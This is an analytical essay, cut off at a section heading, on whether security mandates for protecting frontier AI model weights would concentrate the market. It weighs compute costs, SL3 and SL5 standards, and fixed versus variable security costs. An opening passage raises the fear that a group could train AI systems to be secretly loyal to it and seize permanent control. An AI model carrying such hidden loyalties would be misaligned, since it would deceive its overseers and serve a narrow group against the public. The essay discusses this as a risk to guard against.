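Fewer developers would also mean more power for those that remain. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that merging all Western AGI development into one project would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. Competing developers have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society access to those systems. A single project would lack these checks and would probably be closely tied to the government. Forethought fears that a small group could use it to seize permanent control, perhaps by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to the group.

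A security rule that left four or five developers would be much less extreme, but even that many might be too few if AI progress is very fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next for the world. With fewer companies able to build AGI, there would be fewer to restrain whichever one built it first.

Those who favour a strict rule can reply that theft also gives someone power, possibly a dictatorship. Laws and courts can restrain a domestic company, but nobody can make a foreign state return a stolen model. Decentralised development may also make high safety standards harder to maintain, as even *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against concentration, acknowledges. Forethought, however, doubts that legal checks would hold once a project became powerful enough to ignore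 them.

The disagreement is partly about which loss would be harder to reverse and partly about whether it is necessary to choose between them. Forethought expects the US government could provide or require strong security for several projects at once, which would reduce the risk of theft without creating a monopoly. It admits that its researchers are not security experts and that this assumption could be wrong.

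### Capability that spreads anyway

Keeping a model secret may only postpone the danger. Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Something that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed strict controls, including secure weights, to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

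Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling uranium has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She thinks long-term controls on AI would become similarly intrusive and would still fail.

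In her view, restriction creates an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Hospitals could stockpile protective equipment, for example, and power companies could repair their software. If the buffer lasts only a year or two, permanently shutting a competitor out of the market is a large sacrifice to make for it.

Toner acknowledges two limits to her objection. First, she supports measures that delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Theft can end that delay early by giving an attacker a model before anyone has prepared, so security is one way to protect the delay. Second, her objection doesn't cover policies aimed at the frontier itself. A state that steals a leading model wants to be ahead now, so being able to get the same capability cheaply in two years is of little use to it. Her objection is therefore strong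 against permanent controls meant to stop terrorists, but much weaker against a rule meant to keep rival states from taking the lead.

### Rich developers with poor security

A company can afford security and still be bad at it. Delaney and Acharya recount that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned details of how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Both companies had plenty of money, though neither incident is known to have involved the theft of weights. Arnold cites a Gladstone AI report that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 which could paralyse a data centre.

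The reply is that the rule should test protection, not wealth. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems with their best methods, including break-ins and unknown software flaws. A developer of any size could pass or fail such a test. A rich company could satisfy a checklist of expensive equipment and remain insecure, although a checklist would be easier to administer.

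Passing a realistic test would still take money and official help, and governments may not offer these equally to all developers. Arnold wants the government to share the cost of security, which he says would strengthen the leading laboratories financially. If only those laboratories received this help, an entrant would have to meet the same standard without it.

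## The view that compute, not security, decides who competes

An entrant that passed every security test would still have to pay for the chips to train a frontier model. People who hold this view think the price of those chips already keeps almost everyone out, so a strict security rule would exclude very few developers that had a real chance of competing.

The position combines two claims from different writers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, but doesn't discuss security. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that developers could protect their model weights at a tolerable cost, but he doesn't call that cost small. Even if both are right, the conclusion that security hardly affects competition holds only if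 security stays cheap compared with compute.

### What the leaders spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four big American technology companies' plans for capital spending, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
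| Total | $720–740 billion |

These sums strain even Amazon. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. But the table overstates the cost of entry, because cloud companies rent much of their capacity to customers.

The accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026 are a better guide. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or about $1 billion a month, went to training, research and internal use of its models rather than to serving customers. The company has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion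 over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Revenue covers most of Anthropic's costs but only about half of OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter at $567 million and OpenAI's at $10.9 billion. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized sales were about $50 billion, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

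An entrant would therefore need investors who could tolerate very large losses. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to raise about $104.8 billion from its share sale and a linked private placement. The buyers in the private placement included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all sell chips or cloud services to AI developers.

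### Who is near the frontier

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. In the spring of 2026, models from four American companies scored within four points of each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain.

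xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, shows that a newcomer can get close to the frontier by buying enough compute. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. SpaceX, now xAI's owner, planned investments of $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The French company Mistral, also founded in 2023, has much less compute and has not produced a frontier model by Epoch AI's measure.

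Chinese open-weight developers have come close on much smaller budgets. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scored only two points lower. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. In cyber capabilities, they were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

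The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to the index, a four-month lag would become seven or eight months. But open models don't have to match the best closed ones to take customers from them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

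### Whether ingenuity can replace compute

The Chinese developers' results are hard to reconcile with the view that compute alone decides who competes. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Such a developer could invent better methods, but testing them takes a lot of compute, and the leaders can afford more tests and higher salaries. The developer could also copy the leaders' discoveries, as several companies did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through problems step by step before answering. But copying takes time, and the leaders can copy the developer's discoveries too.

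The most promising method is to train a model on a better model's answers, loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this can cut the compute needed several times over, but probably not tenfold. The savings also shrink as the copy gets smaller. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 model got 71.5% right, while a mid-sized model trained on its answers got 62.1% and a very small one got 33.8%.

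Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, rejects the premise and argues that expensive training gives no lasting protection against competitors. His main example is R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. That figure understates the cost of entry because it leaves out much of the research behind the model, and Brundage is sure the total was far higher. Grogan's GPT-5 example is stronger, since OpenAI trained that model with less initial compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by doing more work on it afterwards.

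If Grogan is right that the cost of training will fall, security will matter more for competition. Spending $500 million on security would add 5% to the cost of a $10 billion project but double the cost of a $500 million one. The view that compute, not security, decides who competes therefore depends on frontier training staying expensive.

### Brundage's case for affordable security

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote his essay soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He was answering "security doomers", his half-joking name for people who think that keeping out state attackers is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth it. He agrees with much of what they say, including that companies are right to worry about the burden of security. He writes that this burden is mainly lost speed, more than staff and equipment, because when fewer employees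 can access the weights, fewer can help improve the model.

No company was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research, or annoyed researchers enough that they left for a competitor, would be untenable. Most measures do far less damage, but adopting them all at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore tighten security gradually and stop short of the level needed to keep out a state. Brundage concludes that complete protection is impractical if each company works alone and tries to protect everything.

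His answer is to protect less and share the cost. He would give up on most algorithmic secrets, since a researcher can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Almost nobody needs the file of weights either, because even researchers can usually work by sending requests to the model. A data centre can therefore let requests and answers through while limiting how much data leaves:

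time needed to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If outbound traffic is limited to ten gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy it, even if nothing else uses the connection. A busy service has to send out much more data than that, so it also needs filters that recognise normal answers.

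Brundage's evidence that such protection can work comes from other fields. The companies that underpin secure websites successfully guard master keys that billions of people depend on every day. This is encouraging, but a master key is tiny and can stay locked away most of the time, whereas an AI company has to load its model's weights onto many chips and keep them running.

Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to cut the cost by paying for better confidential computing and for free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to take it. He thinks these public resources would be especially valuable to developers with less money. Society would pay once for what every company now pays for separately. But he admits that nobody knows how cheap strong security can become. His forecast of a tolerable cost depends on collective spending, so an entrant could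 not count on it today.

Anthropic's experience supports his view that the main burden is lost time. The company delayed initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The delay was about a quarter of the average lag between open and closed models. This is a single case, and later models might not need the same delay, but a month seems significant in such a close race.

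Security could also hurt entrants without directly adding to their costs. A developer with little compute relies on ideas that spread from the leaders through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. If the leaders kept their methods as secret as their weights, that developer would have to rediscover more for itself. Brundage's plan largely avoids this problem because it leaves most ideas unprotected.

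### Developers just below the frontier

Critics of security mandates can accept that compute is by far the largest cost and still object that a mandate could exclude the few developers that could only just afford to compete without it.

Suppose a developer expects to earn *R* from a frontier model, has to spend *K* on compute and everything else except security, and would have to spend *S* to meet the rule. It goes ahead if *R* is greater than *K* + *S*. The rule changes its decision only when

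*K* < *R* < *K* + *S*.

If *K* is $9 billion and *S* is $1.5 billion, a developer that expects to earn $10 billion would enter without the rule but not with it, even though security adds only a sixth to its other costs. A developer that expects $8 billion stays out either way, and one that expects $20 billion enters either way.

Losing even one such developer could matter in a market this small. On the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, five equal firms score 2,000 and four score 2,500, a far larger change than the GDPR caused among web vendors. But nobody has shown how many developers are in this position, and forecasts are rough; OpenAI's quarterly results were nearly 20% below its internal projections. A security cost of 2% or 3% is unlikely to deter an investor who accepts that much uncertainty, but the cost might well do so if Ladish is right that SL5 could take a third of the budget. The size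 of the cost for a smaller developer depends on how much of it is fixed.

### Foreign developers outside the mandate

An American security mandate would bind American entrants but would not normally reach a developer in Beijing or Paris. The United States could make compliance a condition of selling in the country, much as the GDPR covers foreign websites that serve Europeans. That would do little about open-weight models, which customers can download and run without buying anything from the developer. A mandate could therefore reduce the number of American competitors without reducing the number of capable developers abroad.

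This makes the loss of a domestic entrant look more wasteful to those who fear entrenchment, but it also limits what the incumbents gain. They profit from a rule only if customers have no alternative, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes technology executives who are turning to open models for routine work, at as little as a fiftieth of the price. Entrenchment would be a greater danger if the government also kept foreign models out, and incumbents who had to pay for security would have a reason to ask for that.

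Those who think compute decides who competes can point out that chips also decide the race between countries. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI thinks these controls make it unlikely that China will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. By that reasoning, export policy affects the number of capable foreign developers more than any American security rule does.

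The foreign dimension is harder for those who would let only secure developers train. Shutting down an insecure American company removes one target for spies, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model a few months later. What the rule protects is mainly the American lead. If it delays the leading developers by *t* months, a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months, and the rule lowers the probability of theft by *d*, it preserves more of the lead than it costs when

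*d* × *L* > *t*.

With a one-month delay, the rule has to cut the chance of theft by more than 14 percentage points if the lead is seven months, and by more than 25 if it is four. The real threshold is probably higher, because a state that stole the weights without the know-how would start to fall behind again. A government that also counted the harm a thief could do with the model, beyond catching up, would accept a longer delay.

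## How much of the cost is fixed and how much grows with scale

A month's delay costs a large developer more than a small one because more of its chips stand idle, but the loss may be the same share of each one's spending. Only fixed security costs, such as the pay of a team that designs secure networks, give the large developer an advantage. A very expensive security rule could therefore leave competition almost unchanged if its costs grow in proportion to scale, while a cheaper rule with mostly fixed costs could favor incumbents.

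### The burden on large and small developers

Let *K* be the amount a developer spends on compute each year, *F* its fixed security cost, and *v* the extra security cost that comes with each dollar of compute. Then

security cost = *F* + *vK*,

and security cost as a share of compute spending = *F*/*K* + *v*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed cost of security *F* is $500 million and the variable cost *v* is 3% of compute spending. A developer that spends $50 billion on compute pays $2 billion for security, or 4% of its compute spending. One that spends $2 billion pays $560 million, or 28%, which is seven times the larger developer's share. If *F* were zero and *v* were 10%, both would pay 10% and size would give no advantage.

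The gap between the two developers depends only on the fixed cost *F*, because *v* adds the same 3% to both shares. The following table keeps *v* at 3% and varies *F*. The middle column is close to what Anthropic would spend on compute in 2026 if it continued at the rate of the first six months of the year, but all the security figures are invented.

| Fixed cost | $2 billion of compute | $18 billion of compute | $50 billion of compute |
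|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| $500 million | 28% | 5.8% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 253% | 31% | 13% |

A developer's size makes little difference if the fixed cost of security is $50 million, but at $5 billion the smallest developer would pay more than twice as much for security as for chips, and a company of Anthropic's size would struggle too.

The formula leaves out costs that are fixed for each site. Suppose guarding and inspecting a site costs $40 million a year. A developer with one site and $2 billion of compute spends the equivalent of 2% of its compute on this, and so does a developer with 25 such sites and $50 billion of compute. If the larger developer put all its chips into five sites, and each still cost $40 million a year to guard and inspect, it would spend only 0.4%. A large developer has an advantage in these costs only if its sites are larger than a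 small developer's.

### Measures that every developer needs

No public accounts break down a developer's security spending by measure. The lists of required measures are more detailed and give some idea of which costs a small company could not avoid.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security measures against organised criminals and insiders, adapted from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They address 31 ways of getting at model weights that RAND considers highly feasible for attackers. RAND thinks six to twelve months would be enough for a developer to introduce the measures gradually.

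A developer with 200 employees has to work through much the same list of SL3 measures as one with 5,000, so a good part of the cost is fixed. But the fixed part may not be large. If each measure took one engineer two weeks, the whole list would take about 11 years of work and cost $4.4 million at $400,000 per engineer per year. That is about 0.2% of a $2 billion compute budget. Some measures also need equipment and continuing attention, so the true figure might be ten times higher, but that would still be only about 2%. SL3 is therefore unlikely to keep out a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

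*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still at version 0.1, contains 43 measures in ten groups. The list is shorter than SL3's, but SL5 is no easier to meet. The SL5 Task Force included only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and new organisational skills. A developer would also have to adopt most of the measures in existing high-security standards.

The standard describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the systems with direct access to the weights sit in even more isolated areas called "weight enclaves". Only software that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Designing this arrangement is mostly a fixed cost, and so is writing the software, because the same tested program can run on a thousand chips or a million.

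However, the cost of checking software grows with the amount of code, and Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines. A startup with a small, tidy codebase would have less to check, so it may spend less on this even while other security measures take up a larger share of its budget.

A counterintelligence team also has a minimum size. The standard calls for a programme in which specialists in information security, personnel, law and physical security work together to look for disloyal staff. Monitoring more employees takes more people, but even a company with 200 employees needs expertise in each of these subjects.

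The cost of certification depends on who does it. Under the standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve its secure rooms, so an entrant wouldn't have to wait for a government inspector. The task force is unsure whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. If a government made the standard compulsory, it would probably want outside inspectors, who would add a fixed cost for reviewing the design and a cost for visiting each site.

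Fixed costs are most prominent in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a strategy for building SL5 facilities that only run finished models. Their systems would have strictly separate parts, and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, would control what moves between them. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that components behave as specified. Proofs get harder as a component gains features, so RAND wants components purpose-built, down to the circuits, with as few features as possible. Most of this effort would go into the first facility, and later ones could reuse the circuits and proofs.

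RAND says developers could build such facilities today with proven technology, although in 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible". The new design is for a narrower task, with fixed software, no training, limited connections and very few visitors. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers and changes its software every week could not easily work this way. RAND also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so somebody still has to pay for the initial engineering.

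### Costs that grow with sites, chips and staff

Many measures in the SL5 standard have both a fixed cost and a cost that grows with scale. The standard gives no prices, so the table below sorts the main measures by what they consist of.

| Measure | Cost that stays about the same | Cost that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network and enclaves | Designing the layout and procedures | Equipment at each site |
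| Approved software | Writing, testing and signing it | Very little |
| Secure chips | Designing their protections | A higher price for each chip |
| Shielding | A design that several sites can share | Walls for each site, an enclosure for each rack |
| Guards and entrances | Procedures and training | A crew and double-door entrances at each site |
| Vetting | Setting up the programme | First and repeat checks on each employee |
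| Links between sites | Choosing two suppliers | At least two encryption devices on each link |
| Screening of outside data | Detection software | Computing time and human review |

Shielding keeps spies from reading data in the signals that hardware gives off. The standard requires shielded rooms and, for enclave systems that process the most sensitive models, shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The cost rises with every rack, but nobody can yet say by how much, because the task force hasn't decided whether a weaker shield would be enough or whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building.

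A secure site needs a minimum number of staff. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. If a site needs people inside day and night, this takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. Employing nine people is a small expense relative to a data centre worth billions, but a much larger one relative to a small test site. The standard also requires someone to respond to alarms within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets, so guards have to be close to every site.

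The cost of vetting grows more directly with the number of employees. The standard would have companies repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest clearance level and every 13 months at the highest. A developer with 1,000 people at the lowest level would repeat about 670 checks a year, and one with 100 people about 67. The burden per employee is the same for both, apart from the cost of setting up the programme.

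Testing chips looks like another cost that grows with size, but it need not grow much. The standard asks developers to test a sample of chips before accepting them. Suppose that 1% of the chips in a delivery have a faulty security feature. If a developer tests *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty chip is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips in a delivery are faulty, testing 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip, whether the delivery contains 5,000 chips or 500,000. The small developer therefore has to test 6% of its chips and the large one only 0.06%. This advantage applies to common faults but not to careful sabotage, because a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss five tampered chips out of 500,000.

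### Who pays to make chips secure

Some costs are fixed for a supplier but grow with scale for its customers. Designing a secure chip costs the chip maker the same amount no matter how many it sells. If it sells the same chip to all its customers, it can recover this cost by charging more per chip, and each developer then pays in proportion to the number of chips it buys.

Suppose a chip maker spends $1 billion adding the protections and sells five million chips. It can recover the money by charging an extra $200 per chip, so a developer that buys 50,000 chips pays an extra $10 million. If that developer had to fund the whole design itself, it would pay $1 billion, or $20,000 per chip. A small developer is therefore much better off if chip makers make security a standard feature than if each buyer has to commission its own.

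Current chips don't have all the protections that SL5 requires. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep outsiders away from their memory, and commercial chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Chip makers settle such features years before a chip goes on sale, so developers have to request them early. A company that buys a large share of a maker's output is more likely to get the features it wants. An entrant may have to accept the features that larger customers asked for, which matters little if those customers also want SL5.

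Approved operations can be harmless individually but leak data in combination, a weakness that a developer could compensate for in software. The standard suggests running only "fused kernels", programs that merge many operations into one, which engineers check for leaks before use. Developers then don't have to persuade a chip maker to fix the problem, but each takes on a complicated programming job. This replaces a per-chip cost with a fixed cost for each developer, which is worse for an entrant unless somebody shares the finished programs.

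### What the published figures leave open

Published figures for strong security measure different things, and none of them gives *F* or *v*.

| Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | About a third of a company's budget | A guess at the cost of SL5 |
| Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars | Building full-scale SL5 facilities |
| RAND | 6 to 12 months | Time to introduce the SL3 measures |
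| Anthropic | More than a month | Delay to the initial training of one model |

The effect of Ladish's 2024 guess on competition depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose he had in mind a company with a $3 billion budget, which would have to spend $1 billion on security. If the whole amount were fixed, an incumbent with a $50 billion budget would spend only 2% of it on security, which would be a large advantage. If the whole amount grew in proportion to the budget, the incumbent would also spend a third, or almost $17 billion, and would gain no advantage.

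Nevo's figure of "tens of billions" covers building whole facilities, without a breakdown, and a large AI data centre is expensive even with ordinary security. If a secure facility cost $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same size $27 billion, security would add 11%. If the ordinary one cost $15 billion, security would double the price. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, which would also look at whether existing buildings are suitable for conversion. Small pilot facilities would follow, which would run models but not train them from scratch. These pilots could help separate the cost of designing the first secure facility from the cost of building another.

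*SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that attackers can mount operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The defender may not have to spend as much, since a cheap measure such as a limit on outgoing data may defeat an expensive attack. However, a single overlooked flaw can also make expensive defences useless. Being small doesn't protect a developer from these attacks, so a small developer can't reduce its defences in proportion to its revenue.

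### Delay

A developer that waits for shielding or an inspection loses money even if the work itself is cheap. The best available guide to the size of this loss comes from a study of delays in getting electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a hypothetical 100-megawatt US data centre with an estimated lifetime value of about $10 billion.

| Delay | Loss of value |
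|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
| 6 months | $353 million |
| 1 year | $543 million |
| 18 months | $877 million |

A one-year delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices, which would take $441 million off the site's value. At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones more than $2 billion of revenue. The loss is smaller than that because most of the revenue arrives later instead of disappearing. If *V* is the value of a site that opens on time, *r* the yearly return that investors expect and *t* the delay in years, a rough estimate of the loss is

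*V* − *V*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ.

With *V* at $10 billion and *r* at 6%, a year's delay costs $566 million, close to the full model's result. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is confidential. Applying their estimates to security assumes that a month's delay costs the same whatever the cause. It may cost more if the chips have already arrived, because expensive equipment then sits unused.

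A delay of a given length costs a large site and a small one the same share of their value, so it belongs mainly in *v*. But an entrant may face longer delays. Suppose a developer's first secure site opens a year late and each later one opens three months late, because the builders have learned from the first. A developer with one site loses 5.4% of the site's value. One with ten sites loses $2.1 billion out of $100 billion, or 2.1%. The larger developer can also keep training at its older sites while it waits, whereas the entrant may have nowhere else to train.

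The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the group aims to let American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. Only a company that had already prepared its buildings, chips and staff could switch that quickly, so the standard concentrates on work that has to start years in advance.

These long preparations could keep out even a well-funded entrant. xAI got close to the frontier soon after its founding by buying many chips quickly. If it had also needed specially designed chips and a purpose-built secure site, it would probably have had to wait for both. An incumbent that began preparing in 2026 would be years ahead of a company founded in 2028, even if both spent the same on security.

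### Slower research

Strong security also takes up researchers' time. Someone who wants to run an experiment may have to wait for permission, and a false alarm may lock them out of their computer. They can discuss their work with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. Delays matter most in trial-and-error work, because each result determines what to try next.

The total slowdown depends on how much of the work is subject to the strictest rules. If *a* is the share of research that needs direct access to the weights, and that research takes *m* times as long as before, then

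time for the whole project = (1 − *a*) + *a* × *m*,

where 1 is the time it would have taken without the rules. If 20% of the work takes twice as long, the project takes 20% longer. If 80% does, it takes 80% longer.

The SL5 standard is designed to keep *a* small. It bars researchers from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave, but lets them try out new ideas more freely in the wider secure network, where AI models may also run experiments in confined environments. Some research, such as studying a model's internal workings, has to take place inside the enclave. Safety research could suffer more than most because much of it involves examining the newest models' internals or testing them in unusual ways.

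If large and small developers organise their research similarly, strict rules slow both by about the same percentage. However, one of the standard's rules would burden mainly large developers. Each weight enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. Large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted storage devices. A company that wanted to train one model across several sites would therefore need a new method, while a developer with only one site would be unaffected. The task force suggests, as a speculative example, exchanging updates once a day on these devices.

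Replacing outside software would be harder on small developers. AI researchers use many free tools, some of which volunteers maintain in their spare time, and any of these tools could contain malicious code. A company can write its own versions, but the work is about the same for a small company as for a large one. The new tools may also have more undiscovered flaws, because people find flaws by using software and far more people use a popular public tool. A large company has more employees to notice problems, but every engineer it hires to write these tools is another person who could plant a flaw.

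The size of the slowdown in practice is still guesswork. Anthropic should get a much better idea from its prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and publishing the results would help other developers plan.

### How entrants could pay less

The fixed cost of security doesn't have to be the same for the tenth developer as for the first. If *m* developers split a design cost *D*, and each pays *A* to adapt the design to its own systems, then

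fixed cost for each developer = *D*/*m* + *A*.

In the earlier example, *F* was $500 million. Suppose $400 million of this was for design and $100 million for adaptation. If five developers split the design cost equally, each has a fixed cost of $180 million. Security then costs the small developer 12% of its compute spending instead of 28%, while the large developer's share falls only from 4% to 3.4%. If the small developer gets the design free, its share falls to 8%. Sharing therefore helps entrants most, even when incumbents receive the same design.

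Some of this sharing has begun. A developer can start from RAND's 262 measures or the draft SL5 standard instead of paying someone to draw up a list. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) analyzes threats and gaps in protection and gives basic recommendations. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of measures to AI systems. Irregular and Anthropic have published design principles for running models with confidential computing.

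Written designs leave a lot of work to the developer. The SL5 standard, for example, sets no limit on how much data an enclave may send out, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines existing standards for the relatively simple case of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It warns that the problem becomes much more complicated with other kinds of hardware, ownership and use. A published design may not fit an entrant that shares a building or also serves customers from it.

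Sharing components would save developers more work than sharing documents. When a manufacturer gets an encryption device certified, every customer benefits from the same certificate. Developers could share approved software similarly. Nevo also wants the US government to license its own technology for detecting tampering and controlling stray signals, which it has sometimes kept secret, so that chip makers can add such protections more cheaply. But a flaw in a shared component would affect every developer that uses it. For encryption between sites, the SL5 standard reduces this risk by requiring two devices from different suppliers, though an entrant then has to pay for both.

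Companies that help develop a design may benefit from it first. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. Entrants will save on design only if they can see the results. Government help with vetting may also reach the leaders first. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers this help to willing companies as part of an effort to secure the most advanced models. A startup that has not yet trained such a model might have to do its own vetting.

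An entrant may have one advantage in being able to plan for security before it builds anything. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on input from 21 experts and concludes that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some measures cannot be added later. It also recommends a security standard for AI data centres, which companies could use to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. That would be particularly useful to a little-known company.

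Suppose that the costs that grow with compute come to 2% for a developer that builds everything securely from the start, and 6% for one that has to convert its existing data centres. A new developer with $2 billion of compute then has a lighter total burden than an incumbent with $50 billion only if

*F*/2 + 0.02 < *F*/50 + 0.06,

with *F* in billions of dollars. This is true when *F* is below about $83 million. With a fixed cost of $500 million, the entrant would pay 27% and the incumbent 7%, so the savings from a fresh start would not come close to making up for its smaller size.

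The incumbents are also building so fast that much of their compute will soon be in new data centres. If they design in strong security now, they will have less to convert later and the entrant's advantage will shrink. An entrant that rents space in an older building may have no such advantage, since the building's owner decides whether to add the shielding.

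## Whether large developers are harder to protect

A large developer can spread the fixed cost of security over more business, but it also has more to defend. It employs more people, runs more sites, buys from more suppliers and keeps more copies of its weights. Its model is probably also more valuable, so spies will work harder to steal it. If these diseconomies of scale are big enough, a small developer could be safer than an incumbent while spending less.

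### More ways in

RAND's report on model weights warns that thieves can still steal a well-defended company's weights if it has left a less secure copy somewhere. Stray copies of other sensitive data led to breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (on a laptop) and Heathrow Airport (on a USB stick).

The number of copies of a developer's model weights tends to grow with its business. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, online service to the public, and customers' own premises. A startup that has just trained its first model has one or two of these to protect, while a company with a full range of products may have all five.

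Suppliers give attackers more ways in. Hackers once exposed the financial information of 110 million customers through air-conditioning systems, according to Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) lists eight companies that Anthropic has large contracts with, mostly for computing. Some mainly supply chips, but others run data centres, and their staff may become insiders too.

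Some risks don't multiply as a developer grows. If a company has ten data centres with the same design, an attack on one can alert the company to threats to the other nine, although a flaw in the design exposes all ten.

### The insider arithmetic

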